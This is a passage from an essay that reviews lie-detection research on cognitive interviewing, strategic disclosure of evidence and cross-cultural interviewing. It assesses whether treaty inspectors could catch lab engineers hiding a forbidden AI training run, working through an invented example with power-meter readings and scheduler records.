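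The length of these checklists may itself be a problem. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies and argue that people detect lies better when they ignore most cues and judge only how detailed a statement is. People given an explicit rule for turning that judgement into a verdict were right 66% of the time, against 59% for people who weighed four cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison with 549 participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* and found 67% and 64%. They count this as a successful replication, but by their own calculation the data were only 1.2 times as likely if the rule helped as if it didn't. The original finding that focusing on detail helps even without an explicit rule did not replicate.

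The replication still suggests that inspectors lose little by using one simple rule, which is easier to write down in advance and apply consistently. But the rule that worked depends on how much detail people give, and engineers' employers limit how much they can give.

### The dispute over accuracy

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined the studies that used mental load, encouragement or unexpected questions, 14 of which also included an ordinary interview for comparison. It found that 71% of statements were classified correctly with these techniques, against 56% with the standard approach. With the techniques, 67% of truths and 67% of lies were classified correctly, compared with 57% of truths and 47% of lies without them. The overall figure of 71% is higher than the 67% for both truths and lies, presumably because it includes studies that didn't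 report the two separately.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage for the new techniques. They objected that the original analysis had mixed the accuracy of human judges with how well a statistical formula could sort true statements from false ones. They also found that accuracy with ordinary interviews was unusually low in these studies, which made the new techniques look better, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

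The original team replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017) that both sides had found a modest improvement, that there were good statistical reasons to average the results, and that whether the comparison groups were unusual depended on the benchmark. They added that the supposed link between unreliable data and high accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

The criticism of the unreliable data is fair. The objection to mixing human judges and formulas matters more for a treaty, because an inspector would not have a formula fitted to a finished set of statements with the lies already labelled. The comparison groups also look odd. In a later set of 23 studies with human judges, Vrij and colleagues report that people who saw ordinary interviews were right only 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing and below the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found across the whole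 literature.

*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) reports that people who saw the new kind of interview in those studies were right 60% of the time. Correcting for publication bias lowered this to 55%, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 61%. The uncorrected figure is 12 points higher than the 48%, while the corrected one is only one point higher than Bond and DePaulo's 54%.

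Mac Giolla and Luke also found that judges who had been told which cues to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who hadn't. This is the most encouraging result in the dispute, since inspectors would certainly be told the cues. If judges were 76% accurate on both truths and lies, a verdict of "lying" would have a likelihood ratio of about 3 (76 ÷ 24). That verdict would raise the chance that a randomly chosen engineer at the invented lab was a lying insider from 2% to about 6%.

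It may not hold up, though. Mac Giolla and Luke warn of publication bias, large differences between studies and a lack of research on people who prepare to beat the technique. In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2024) briefly trained about half of 87 participants to look for complications, events that make a story less simple ("we waited at different entrances"). The trained participants looked for complications but didn't spot them accurately, and their verdicts were no better than those of untrained participants. The researchers wonder whether the training was too short.

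Outsiders also have trouble checking the research on complications. In *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021), complications distinguished honest people from liars better than the total number of details did, with a *d* of 0.51 to 0.62. Coders had to decide what counted as a complication in each transcript, and small changes in such decisions can produce an effect where none exists. Neequaye (2025), in *Reproducibility in lie detection research*, reviewed 30 publications on this cue. The definitions were consistent and the results looked as though they might replicate, but the coding instructions and raw data were not publicly available. Without them, researchers can explain away a failed study by pointing to details that nobody else can see.

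The doubts don't show that the techniques are useless. An inspector with some training might reach about 60% accuracy with them, but there is a fair chance that they work no better than an ordinary interview.

### Where to draw the line

Even a real difference between groups may say little about one engineer. If honest people's scores and liars' scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the best place for a cut-off is halfway between the two averages, half of *d* from each. The share of people on the correct side of it is then:

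**share correct = Φ(d ÷ 2)**

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle. For *d* = 0.49, Φ(0.245) is about 0.60.

To catch more liars, inspectors must raise the cut-off. To catch 95% of them, it must be 1.645 standard deviations above the liars' average. That is 1.645 − *d* above the honest average, so the share of honest people who fall below it is Φ(1.645 − *d*). The same reasoning gives the share of liars inspectors would catch if they were willing to disbelieve only 1% of honest people.

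| Method | *d* | Correct at the best cut-off | Truths disbelieved when catching 95% of lies | Lies caught when disbelieving 1% of truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable details | 0.49 | 60% | 88% | 3% |
| Criteria-based scoring, 39 studies of adults | 0.55 | 61% | 86% | 4% |
| Checkable details, after a request for them | 0.80 | 66% | 80% | 6% |
| Criteria-based scoring, optimistic estimate | 1.01 | 69% | 74% | 9% |

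The trade-off in the last row is close to the one Brennen and Magnussen cite for criteria-based scoring. The more modest estimate in the second row gives a worse trade-off.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors know where the averages are, which they wouldn't. Taylor, Maroño and Warmelink examined this problem in their part of Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2019), *'Language of lies'*, using studies of model statements and unexpected questions that counted the details people gave. With a cut-off that wrongly classed half of the honest participants as liars, model statements caught 74% of liars on average and unexpected questions caught 62%. With a cut-off that misclassified no honest participants, the share of liars caught ranged from zero to 88% depending on the study. The groups in such studies are small, whereas the invented lab's 980 honest staff would surely include somebody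 who says almost nothing.

They also found no single cut-off that worked everywhere. Any one cut-off would have misclassified either all the honest participants in one study or all the liars in another, because the amount people say depends on what they are asked about and how. An inspector therefore can't apply a cut-off from a psychology study to cluster engineers.

### Routine work and confidentiality

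In the studies of complications that Vrij, Palena and colleagues combined, people described a trip, an unusual event, or a spy mission they had just carried out for the experiment. An engineer who restarted jobs on 20 similar days in March will have trouble telling them apart and may remember nothing that makes a good story. The researchers acknowledge in the same paper that some events can be described in much more detail than others and that some people talk more.

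It also counts two signs of lying that honest engineers would routinely show. One is the "common knowledge detail", a stereotyped description that anyone could give, such as "we watched the dashboards and fixed whatever broke". Many engineers could accurately sum up their month that way. The other is the "self-handicapping strategy", in which a person gives a reason for not providing information. "I can't go into that, because it's confidential" would qualify, even if the agreement itself forbids the engineer to answer.

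With a *d* of 0.55 for criteria-based scoring and a cut-off halfway between the average scores of honest people and liars, interviewers would disbelieve 39% of honest people. These studies did not measure how much confidentiality and a dull month lower an honest engineer's score, so as a rough estimate I assume half a standard deviation. Interviewers using the same cut-off would then disbelieve about 59% of honest engineers. They would disbelieve 61% of liars if liars' scores stayed the same, so the score would be almost worthless.

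Inspectors may not be able to get around this by checking whether an engineer's account of March is thinner than her account of a month that nobody suspects. In the two mission experiments, liars were also brief about the parts they described truthfully, so both accounts could be thin.

The memory problem also affects unexpected questions. Some of the best results for these questions come from tests on people pretending to be somebody else. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* reports identifying such people with around 95% accuracy from their errors and mouse movements as they answered. Honest people can answer almost any question about their own identity without thinking, but an honest engineer asked who had the next desk in the second week of March may have no idea, and her hesitation will look like a liar's.

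Inspectors could ask about events that people tend to remember, such as a job that failed on a holiday weekend, a colleague who disappeared for a month, or a time when somebody took their chips away without explaining why. These questions ask for little that a lab could call a trade secret, and a cover story might not include such events. An engineer who recalls none is not necessarily lying, since many months pass without one.

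The fairest comparison would be with the answers of other people who do the same job under the same rules, scored by someone who doesn't know whom the inspectors suspect. If most of the cluster team can name two or three incidents from March and one member can name none, that is a reason to ask her more questions, though she may just have been on leave.

A model statement could also help with confidentiality. Instead of an account of a day out, inspectors could play a recording of an engineer from an unrelated company describing an ordinary month on a cluster, in words the lab's lawyers have approved in advance. Honest staff would learn how much they are allowed to say and how much detail the inspector wants. But an employee who knew of a violation would also learn what a convincing answer sounds like.

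## Testing answers against evidence and colleagues' accounts

Inspectors have a better chance of catching a lie if they already have evidence about the answer. An engineer hiding a training run doesn't know which facts the inspector has, so she may deny one of them, which gives the inspector a contradiction that other people can check. Brennen and Magnussen, who doubt nearly every other way of spotting lies from what people say, consider this by far the most promising method for human interviewers. The drawback for a treaty is that inspectors need the evidence before the interview. Honest engineers will also contradict the evidence, though less often than liars.

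### Asking first and revealing later

In the strategic use of evidence, the inspector holds back what they already know, then reveals it in steps to see whether the interviewee's account fits. Vrij and colleagues explain that liars leave out incriminating facts when they can choose what to say and deny them when asked directly.

Suppose the lab has declared that a block of chips ran only short tests of a finished chatbot in March, but the inspectors have records of one very long job. They might interview the cluster engineer like this:

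1. Before the interview, the inspectors list every innocent reason they can think of for the long job, such as a hardware test.
2. The inspector asks for a free account. "Tell me what that block was doing in March." An engineer with something to hide can leave out the long job.
3. The inspector asks questions that close off the innocent explanations without revealing the evidence. "Did anyone test the hardware that month? Did another team borrow the chips? How long did the longest job run?" If the engineer rules out a hardware test now, she can't easily use it as an excuse later. An engineer who remembers a real hardware test has several chances to mention it before anyone challenges her.
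4. The inspector reveals the evidence, starting with a vague version and ending with an exact one, and asks for an explanation at each step.

The last step uses a grid called the Evidence Framing Matrix, which sorts ways of presenting evidence by how strong the source sounds and how precise the claim is. In the example that Vrij and colleagues give, a police officer first mentions having information that the suspect recently visited a railway station. The officer ends by describing security camera footage of the suspect taking a package from a particular deposit box at a stated time. For the cluster engineer, the grid might look like this (the scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips):

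| | Vague claim | Exact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We've heard that the block was unusually busy in March." | "We've heard that one job held the whole block from 9 to 28 March." |
| Strong source | "Our power meter shows that the block was unusually busy in March." | "Our power meter and your scheduler show that one job held the whole block from 9 to 28 March." |

The inspector would start with a vague description of the evidence and finish with the most specific one. A liar who hears only that the block was busy may admit a little, perhaps that the team had to repeat some tests. When the inspector then gives the dates, the liar has to change her story again, so she contradicts her earlier answers as well as the records.

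### Experiments on when to reveal evidence

In a typical experiment, some participants commit a mock crime and others do something similar but legal that leaves the same kind of evidence. An interviewer questions all of them, and all try to seem innocent. Researchers then count how often each person's statement conflicts with the evidence.

Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013) ran the first test of the grid in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, using a mock theft with 195 participants. Guilty and innocent people differed more when the interviewer revealed the evidence late than at the start, and they differed most when the interviewer revealed the late evidence in steps from vague to exact.

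Vrij and colleagues report that an analysis of eight studies found that honest people and liars differed by *d* = 1.06 in how well their statements matched the evidence. Oleszkiewicz and Watson updated that analysis in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021). They compared guilty with innocent suspects under early and late disclosure, and added studies in which interviewers revealed evidence gradually to guilty suspects. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and more often when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually than when the interviewer revealed it early.

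Brennen and Magnussen put the updated figure at 1.72. They count eight studies with 16 effect sizes (measured differences between groups) but also refer to 16 studies, so it is unclear which analysis the count describes. Either way, there are few studies. Oleszkiewicz and Watson advise considerable caution about the size of some effects, because small studies seem to have inflated them, and much of the research comes from Granhag's and Hartwig's laboratories.

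Under the same bell-curve assumptions as for checklist scoring, the best cut-off would classify about 70% of people correctly at a *d* of 1.06 and about 80% at 1.72. If inspectors were willing to disbelieve only one honest person in 100, they would still miss most liars, catching about 10% at the lower *d* and 27% at the higher. That is better than any of the methods that rely on a statement's wording alone.

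It is also unclear whether inspectors should save all the evidence for the end or reveal it topic by topic. In *Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2013), Sorochinski, Hartwig and colleagues had 86 students collect and deliver either a book or a package that supposedly contained bomb parts. The interviewers held nine pieces of ambiguous evidence, such as security records and fingerprints. The gap between guilty and innocent students was largest when interviewers revealed everything at the end (*d* = 1.61), smaller when they revealed evidence after each topic (0.93) and smallest when they revealed it at the start (0.65). Only the gap for revealing evidence at the end was statistically reliable, and a test found no clear effect of timing on the size of the gap, so the ranking is tentative. An earlier study by Dando and Bull found that people judged suspects most accurately when the interviewer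 revealed evidence gradually.

Honest engineers may omit or contradict evidence, as the innocent students did. On average, the students failed to mention facts that would have accounted for more than five of the nine pieces of evidence, though they were describing something they had just done. They also contradicted the evidence more when the interviewer revealed it topic by topic. Sorochinski and colleagues suspect that the students became wary once they learned that evidence existed, and distanced themselves from it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by finishing all their questions before revealing any evidence, then going through it from vague to exact.

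### Questioning colleagues separately

Two engineers who tell the same lie can often keep their stories consistent when interviewed separately. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviews 20 studies, most of them about pairs, and reports that liars who had planned together were often as consistent as honest people. Liars agree on a simple story and repeat it, while honest people see no need to prepare and reconstruct the event from memory, each forgetting some details and recalling others. Inspectors who treat disagreement alone as a sign of lying will therefore accuse many honest colleagues.

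Unexpected questions make it harder for liars to agree. Two employees hiding a violation may have agreed on what to say about the chatbot tests, but probably not on who sat where when the team planned them. If the meeting never happened, each has to invent an answer, while honest colleagues can both remember the same meeting. In one study of pairs, liars agreed with each other less than honest people did, but only on unexpected questions, such as ones about the layout of a place. Accuracy in that study ranged from 60% to 80%. Most later studies that Vernham and colleagues review found a similar pattern, though in one of them honest people were more consistent on expected questions too.

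How well this would work at a lab depends heavily on memory. Suppose each question has four equally plausible answers. Two liars who pick at random will agree 25% of the time. If honest colleagues each remember the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random, two of them will agree about 65% of the time, so a disagreement is about twice as likely from liars as from honest people. But if the meeting was nine months ago and honest colleagues remember correctly only half the time, they will agree on just 33% of questions, and a disagreement will be almost no evidence of lying. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that inspectors should compare accounts of recent weeks, or of events too striking to forget.

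In the experiments, the members of each group either all lied or all told the truth, and they generally knew the same things. Vernham and colleagues found no study of groups whose members knew different amounts, as staff would at a lab that had divided up its secret work. The most useful pair to interview could be an engineer who knows about the hidden run and a colleague who unwittingly worked on part of it, because the colleague has no cover story to protect. But the colleague may have seen too little to contradict the engineer's account.

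Inspectors should interview colleagues separately but at the same time, so that the colleagues cannot compare questions beforehand. Inspectors should also write down their judgement of each person straight after the interview, since some studies found that observers judged groups better this way than when they waited until they had seen everyone.

### Asking again without warning

Repeating an interview may not help either, because liars who expect a second interview memorise their first answers, while honest people's memories change. In several experiments, liars were at least as consistent across interviews as honest people.

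Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, tried to make it harder for liars to repeat their answers. Half of their 48 students stole a wallet, and the rest did small tasks in an office, such as playing Tetris. The thieves had to pretend they had done the office tasks, and could first ask the experimenter anything about them. They asked 215 questions in total, only five of them about side details, such as what was on the walls. Interviewers then asked every student 16 quick questions about the office, and a week later different interviewers asked the same questions again without warning.

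The honest students gave the same answer both times to 89% of the questions, and the thieves to 71%. A statistical formula based on this difference classified 69% of the students correctly. Evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", made up 28% of the thieves' answers and 6% of the honest students', and a formula using them classified 88% correctly. The interviewers, who relied on their own judgement, were right 54% of the time.

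In a follow-up, *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) gave the transcripts to 475 students and 142 police officers. Students who counted consistent answers were right 65% of the time, and those who counted evasive answers were right 87% of the time. The figures for officers were 60% and 85%. However, the researchers had taken the cut-offs from the same interviews, so accuracy would probably be lower with new interviewees.

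Evasive answers would not work as well as a sign of lying at an AI lab. The honest students were describing a room they had just left, whereas an engineer who says in December that she can't remember a day in March is probably telling the truth. An inspector who visits regularly also loses the advantage of surprise. On each visit, it might be best to ask mostly new questions and include two or three old ones whose answers are in records the inspector already has.

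### Power readings that don't fit the declaration

If readings from the power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose implied more computing than the declared work accounted for, inspectors could ask staff about the difference.

Suppose that the block has 600 H100 chips, and that the lab declared chatbot tests for all of March. Such tests tend to run in bursts, but the inspectors' meter shows that the block drew close to its maximum power for 20 days, with a brief dip every hour, as might happen when a training run pauses to save its progress. The scheduler records show one job on all 600 chips from 9 to 28 March, under an account called "infra-misc". By the MIRI team's figures, 600 such chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

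The mismatch could have an innocent explanation. New or repaired chips often go through a long test at full load, known as a burn-in. A permitted job that someone forgot to declare, such as using the chatbot to write training data for another product, could also keep chips busy for weeks.

The inspectors question two engineers separately. One is honest and knows nothing of any violation, and the other knows about the hidden run. They might answer like this:

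| Inspector's prompt | Honest engineer | Engineer who knows of the run |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about the block in March." | "Mostly chatbot tests. We lost the chips for a week or so. My manager said it was a burn-in." | "Chatbot tests all month. It was pretty routine." |
| "Did anyone else use it?" | "The hardware team, I suppose, if it was a burn-in." | "No, just our team." |
| "How long was the longest job?" | "Ours took a few hours. I don't know about theirs." | "Overnight, maybe." |
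| "We've heard that the block was unusually busy." | "That must have been the burn-in." | "We did have to rerun a lot of tests." |
| "One job held all 600 chips from 9 to 28 March." | "That long? I'd have said a week." | "Oh, that was the burn-in. I'd forgotten about it." |

Both engineers contradict the records. The honest one misjudges the length of the interruption, which matters little because people often misjudge how long something took. She might also get the dates wrong or not recognise the account name. Even a correct memory can seem to conflict with the records if the scheduler logs times in UTC. A job that starts at 11 p.m. UTC on 8 March starts at 7 a.m. on 9 March in Beijing.

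The other engineer's answers are more suspicious. She said that nobody else had used the block, and she would have had trouble overlooking the loss of 600 chips for nearly three weeks. As soon as the evidence ruled out her first explanation, she offered a new one that conflicts with what she said earlier. She could still be honest if she was on leave for most of March and was embarrassed to admit how little she knew. The inspector should ask about that before writing anything down.

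The honest engineer's answer may be the most useful in the table, since she named someone to check with. After a real burn-in, the hardware team would have a report, a list of the chips tested and probably a reason for testing them. If the team has no such report, the manager may have given her a cover story that she believed and repeated. If the report exists and matches the power readings, the mismatch has an ordinary explanation and both engineers probably did nothing wrong, even if one of them forgot something.

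An inspector could also ask each engineer about February, when the records and the declaration agree, and check those answers against the scheduler too. If an engineer gets as much wrong about February as about March, her mistakes about March are weak evidence that she is hiding something.

### When inspectors have no evidence

To test an interviewee's answers, inspectors must already have reliable information from another source. UN inspectors in Iraq could confront officials with import records for growth medium, but the equipment to produce comparable records may not exist in the early years of an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with power sensors, so at first inspectors might have to rely on electricity bills, chip purchases and published papers. Checking answers this way would also do little to uncover small forbidden experiments, which leave few traces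 outside the lab's own files.

Evidence the lab supplied is less useful for this purpose, because the lab knows what it handed over and can work out what inspectors will ask. Readings from the inspectors' own meter are better, but the lab can probably measure its own power use too. A well-briefed engineer might therefore know what evidence the interviewer has, while participants in the experiments usually had to guess.

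Inspectors could also use one employee's statement as evidence when they question another. The vague, weakly sourced phrasing in the grid gives the first employee some protection against being identified, but the exact version could identify her if only three people were in the room. Inspectors should therefore use nothing more specific than the vague version unless a record also supports the claim.

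### When the evidence is wrong

In the experiments the evidence is nearly always correct, because the researchers staged the event. Van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021), in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, gave 50 police interviewers, who averaged 15 years' experience, a set of evidence that included a witness's lie about hearing the suspect try to sell a phone. The suspects, played by students, truthfully denied the conversation, said that the witness was unreliable and gave an alibi that the police could check.

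Only 11 interviewers visibly took this up, for example by saying they would look into it. Another 35 moved on without showing whether they had noticed, and four favoured the witness's version to some degree. More experienced interviewers responded less well, though van Beek and colleagues suspect some of them had older training. In a questionnaire afterwards, 11 of the 35 showed they had kept an open mind, but one called the suspect's truthful denial a clear sign of lying.

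The interviewers were following a plan for which evidence to reveal and in what order, which may have made it easier to pass over a good answer. A treaty inspector conducting a structured interview could make the same mistake. The inspector's plan should therefore have them ask, after revealing each piece of evidence, how it could be wrong, then repeat the answer back and write down what would confirm the answer. A colleague who did not conduct the interview should check those points before anyone reports a contradiction. Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones make the related suggestion in *Proximity based evidence disclosure* that interviewers be trained to reveal evidence in a way that tests its reliability.

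At an AI lab, the meter might also cover a neighbouring block, or someone might have reused an old account name. A false reading could do more damage than no reading, because it would make an honest engineer who says the block was quiet look like a liar. If inspectors question five honest engineers and all five say the block was quiet, the inspectors should suspect the meter.

### Too slow to screen a whole lab

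Brennen and Magnussen say that strategic use of evidence suits investigations of a few people, often only one, and would not work for checking airline passengers. It would also be a slow way to question a lab's whole technical staff. If two inspectors spend a day and a half preparing and conducting each interview, 20 inspectors would need about 150 working days to question all 1,000 at the invented lab. The same team could question the eight people who ran the suspicious block in little more than a day.

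Inspectors could hold short, routine interviews with a random sample of staff and long ones mainly with people whose work appears in a mismatch. They should include a few engineers from blocks with no mismatch in the long interviews, so that the lab can't infer from the choice of interviewees what the inspectors have found. Those engineers' answers would also show how often honest staff at this lab contradict its records.

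### What an interview adds to strong records

An interview is most useful when the records are suspicious but far from conclusive. Suppose the power readings have raised the chance that the lab is cheating to 20%, and an engineer says that nobody else used the block. Assume that half of the cluster engineers at a cheating lab know about the run and that 60% of those would say this. Assume also that 15% of engineers who know of no such run, at either kind of lab, would say it by mistake. The statement is 2.5 times as likely at a cheating lab as at a compliant one, so it raises the chance of cheating from 20% to about 38%. If the records had already put the chance at 95%, the same statement would raise it only to about 98%, which would hardly change what the inspectors did next.

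Strong records still leave gaps that an interview might fill, such as who ordered the run and whether there is another site. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, May, Granhag and Tekin (2017) tested whether evidence about one part of a crime can help an interviewer learn about another. All 88 participants carried out a mock crime in three stages, and the interviewer had evidence about only the first two. Participants revealed more about the third stage when the interviewer drew out contradictions about the first two, then let them comment without judging them, than when the interviewer revealed all the evidence at the start. They seem to have overestimated how much the interviewer knew.

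Other researchers have not found the same benefit. Polman (2021), in *The Influence of Evidence Disclosure Timing and Strength on Statement-Evidence Inconsistencies*, found that disclosing evidence late produced more contradictions among 101 participants but no more new information. In *What to reveal and what to conceal*, guilty suspects revealed side details but withheld the central part of the crime, whether or not the interviewer disclosed evidence. An engineer at the invented lab might admit that the long job was not a burn-in and say which team ran it, without mentioning a second data centre.

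## Interviewing through interpreters and across cultures

American inspectors would probably be slightly worse at telling whether Chinese engineers were lying than at telling whether Americans were, and even with Americans they would do barely better than guessing. They would also wrongly disbelieve more of the honest Chinese engineers, and would hear less detail from anyone who spoke through an interpreter. The extra suspicion matters most for a treaty, because inspectors could then find more apparent liars at a Chinese lab than at an American lab that complied equally well.

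The evidence is thin. Most participants in these experiments were students, few were Chinese, and none of the experiments had American interviewers questioning Chinese professionals.

### Slightly lower accuracy

In 1990 Charles Bond and his colleagues filmed American and Jordanian students describing people they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully, and had other students watch the videos without sound. Castillo (2015), in *The Detection of Deception in Cross-Cultural Contexts*, reports that the viewers judged their compatriots correctly about 58% of the time and foreigners 50% of the time. In 2000 Bond and Atoum ran another test with sound, adding Indians to the Americans and Jordanians. Judges were right 54.3% of the time within their own culture and 51.7% across cultures, both slightly better than chance. Al-Smadi (2000), in *Detection of deceptive behavior*, also found that 40 Jordanian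 and 32 Malaysian students could detect lies across cultures from video with sound.

Accuracy falls by only about three percentage points because it is so low to begin with. Bond's results don't support the claim by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, that accuracy with people from another culture falls below chance.

Lies are also harder to detect when the speaker is using a second language. For *Detecting deception in second‐language speakers*, Da Silva and Leach (2013) filmed 30 native and second-language speakers of English who lied or told the truth about a transgression, and 51 students judged them. The students were better at telling lies from truth when judging native speakers. Leach and colleagues found the same with 284 judges in *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non‐native Speakers' Deception*.

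Studies disagree about how a speaker's fluency affects lie detection. In Solodukhin's *The effect of target language proficiency on deception detection among undergraduate students*, 132 people judged 56 speakers, from beginners to native speakers, and were least accurate with the beginners. In a study summarised by Palo Alto University, judges were most accurate with the least fluent speakers. An inspector therefore can't assume that poor English will make an engineer's lies easier or harder to spot.

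Hearing a foreign speaker's voice may be part of what makes their lies hard to detect. In *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, 128 people judged interview clips, and they were better at telling second-language liars from honest speakers when they read a transcript or watched silent video than when they could hear the voice. Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* that accuracy in Bond and Atoum's study also fell most among judges who could hear the speaker but not see them. A colleague who reads the transcript might therefore judge a Chinese engineer's English answers better than the inspector who heard them.

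Inspectorates would gain little by searching for interviewers who are unusually good at telling when foreigners are lying. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) had 126 English speakers judge German speakers they could not understand, and found no individual differences in their ability to detect lies.

### Honest people who seem to be lying

People tend to believe native speakers, and this tendency weakens or reverses when the speaker is using a second language. It can look like skill. Castillo describes a 2005 study by Cheng and Broadhurst in which 31 Hong Kong students gave true or false opinions on capital punishment, in Cantonese or English, and 27 other students judged them. The judges caught more of the liars who spoke English, but they also recognised fewer of the honest people who did. They may simply have trusted English speakers less. (The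 study was small, and Castillo criticises it for describing the speakers' behaviour without proper statistical tests.)

Castillo, Tyson and Mallard found in 2014 that Australian viewers were more inclined to believe Australian speakers than Colombian ones. They showed 71 Australians 24 clips of speakers from the two countries and calculated a score, *c*, for how strongly the viewers leaned towards belief, with zero meaning no leaning. The average was 0.32 for Australian speakers and 0.06 for Colombians, some of whom spoke Spanish and some English.

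A rough calculation shows what this could do to honest engineers. In Bond and DePaulo's averages, liars and honest people come across as about 0.2 standard deviations apart. With that gap, and Φ again standing for the share of a bell curve below a given point:

**share of true statements disbelieved = Φ(−0.1 − *c*)**

The inspectors would disbelieve about 34% of true statements at a *c* of 0.32 and about 44% at 0.06. If they interviewed 50 staff at the invented lab and 49 were honest, they would disbelieve on average about 17 honest people at 0.32 and 21 at 0.06. They would also catch more liars at 0.06, about 52% instead of 41%, because they would doubt everyone more.

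Inspectors could make this mistake without hostility towards the other nationality. In a 1992 experiment that Castillo describes, Vrij and Winkel filmed Dutch and Surinamese actors giving statements, each using the gestures and smiles typical of one group or the other. Dutch police officers found both sets of actors more suspicious when they behaved in the Surinamese way, and skin colour made no difference. Two years later, 175 officers reacted the same way to a Surinamese manner of speaking, though not to the accent. The officers seem to have taken unfamiliar behaviour as a sign of guilt.

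Speaking a second language also takes effort, so an honest speaker may hesitate and look tense, which many people take for signs of lying. In *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, second-language speakers were more likely than native speakers to report feeling nervous, finding the interview mentally hard and watching their own behaviour.

The bias can persist when the interviewer shares the interviewee's language. Dando, Taylor and Sandham (2023), in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, interviewed 88 Indian students at a British university, half of them in Hindi and half in English, and 48 British students in English. A British Indian woman interviewed all the Indian students. The honest students had spent 15 minutes in a café. The liars had forged a signature and taken £5 from a wallet, and had to pretend they had been in the café. British readers who spoke only English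 counted the details in the transcripts, translated where necessary, and rated each account's plausibility on a seven-point scale.

| Interviewees | Details, honest | Details, lying | Plausibility, honest | Plausibility, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, in English | 63 | 27 | 5.22 | 2.92 |
| Indian, in Hindi | 71 | 24 | 4.35 | 3.82 |
| Indian, in English | 66 | 23 | 3.90 | 3.09 |

Honest Indian students gave at least as many details as honest British students, but the readers found them less plausible. The gap in plausibility between honest students and liars was 2.3 points for the British students, but only 0.5 for Indian students speaking Hindi and 0.8 for Indian students speaking English. An honest Indian student speaking English seemed about as plausible as an Indian student lying in Hindi.

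Counting details worked much better than judging plausibility, though probably not as well as the table suggests. The gap between liars and honest people was far larger than in most research, perhaps because the liars had only ten minutes to invent a visit that the honest people had just made. An engineer hiding a training run would have had months to prepare a story.

### Shorter accounts

Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural verbal deception*, offer the most direct evidence about Chinese interviewees. They interviewed 153 British, Chinese and Arab pairs about a visit to a nearby restaurant, which some pairs had made and others had invented. More of the 17 speech features they examined differed between cultures than between liars and honest people. According to Tache, Warmelink and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching,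 and timeline methods*, British people gave more details than the other two groups about what they saw and did and where things were, but honest people gave more details than liars in every group.

If Americans resemble the British in this respect, an American inspector could mistake an ordinary Chinese account for a thin one. A Chinese inspector in California might believe an American liar because he talked so freely.

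People's backgrounds may also affect what they leave out when they lie. Taylor and colleagues recruited 320 people at community and religious centres in north-west England, 80 each of Black African, South Asian, White European and White British background. Each person wrote one true account and one false one in English, about either an experience or an opinion. When White British participants lied about experiences, they tended to say "I" less and give fewer perceptual details. Black African participants tended to do the opposite. The correlations were small, between 0.15 and 0.25, and Taylor and colleagues say that an interviewer would probably struggle to notice the differences. The pattern did not appear in lies about opinions.

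None of these participants was Chinese, and the theory behind the study did not transfer well. Taylor and colleagues had divided cultures into individualist ones, which put personal goals first, and collectivist ones, which give more weight to the group. Tache and colleagues interviewed 132 students from many countries in English about their next trip home. The largest group, 22 students, came from mainland China. Contrary to prediction, students from collectivist countries said "we" less than the others did. None of the word counts distinguished liars from honest people, even when the interviewers asked unexpected questions. An inspector should not treat an engineer's choice between "I restarted the job" and "we restarted it" as evidence of lying or honesty.

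Interpreters shorten accounts further. In an experiment by Ewens, Vrij and colleagues (2016), people who spoke through an interpreter gave less detail than people who spoke for themselves, even those using a foreign language. The interpreter may have condensed some answers, and people may say less when they have to keep stopping. But a difference between honest people and liars can survive interpretation. Nahari and colleagues tabulate a result from the same year in which interviewees heard a model statement, a recorded example of a detailed account, and answered through an interpreter. Honest people gave about 67 details and liars about 28. (The table gives exactly the same figure, 27.97, for the liars' average and for the spread of the honest group's scores, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

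Other trials of questions that draw out detail have had mixed results outside the West. CREST summarises a 2019 trial in which half of a group of Arab interviewees heard a recorded model statement. They gave more detail than the others, but the recording helped liars as much as honest people. Vrij and colleagues describe a test with Russians and South Koreans in which a model statement brought out complications as a sign of honesty, as it had with British people.

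Sketching worked less well in a second experiment by Tache and colleagues. The participants were 113 students who were not native English speakers, ten of them from China. They moved some exam papers, then sketched the handover and laid out the events on a timeline. Neither task separated liars from honest people, but data losses left only 96 sketches and 75 timelines, too few to rule out a modest effect. Inspectors could still use sketches and timelines to get more information from Chinese staff, but they have little reason to expect these methods to expose liars.

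### Modesty, hierarchy and loyalty

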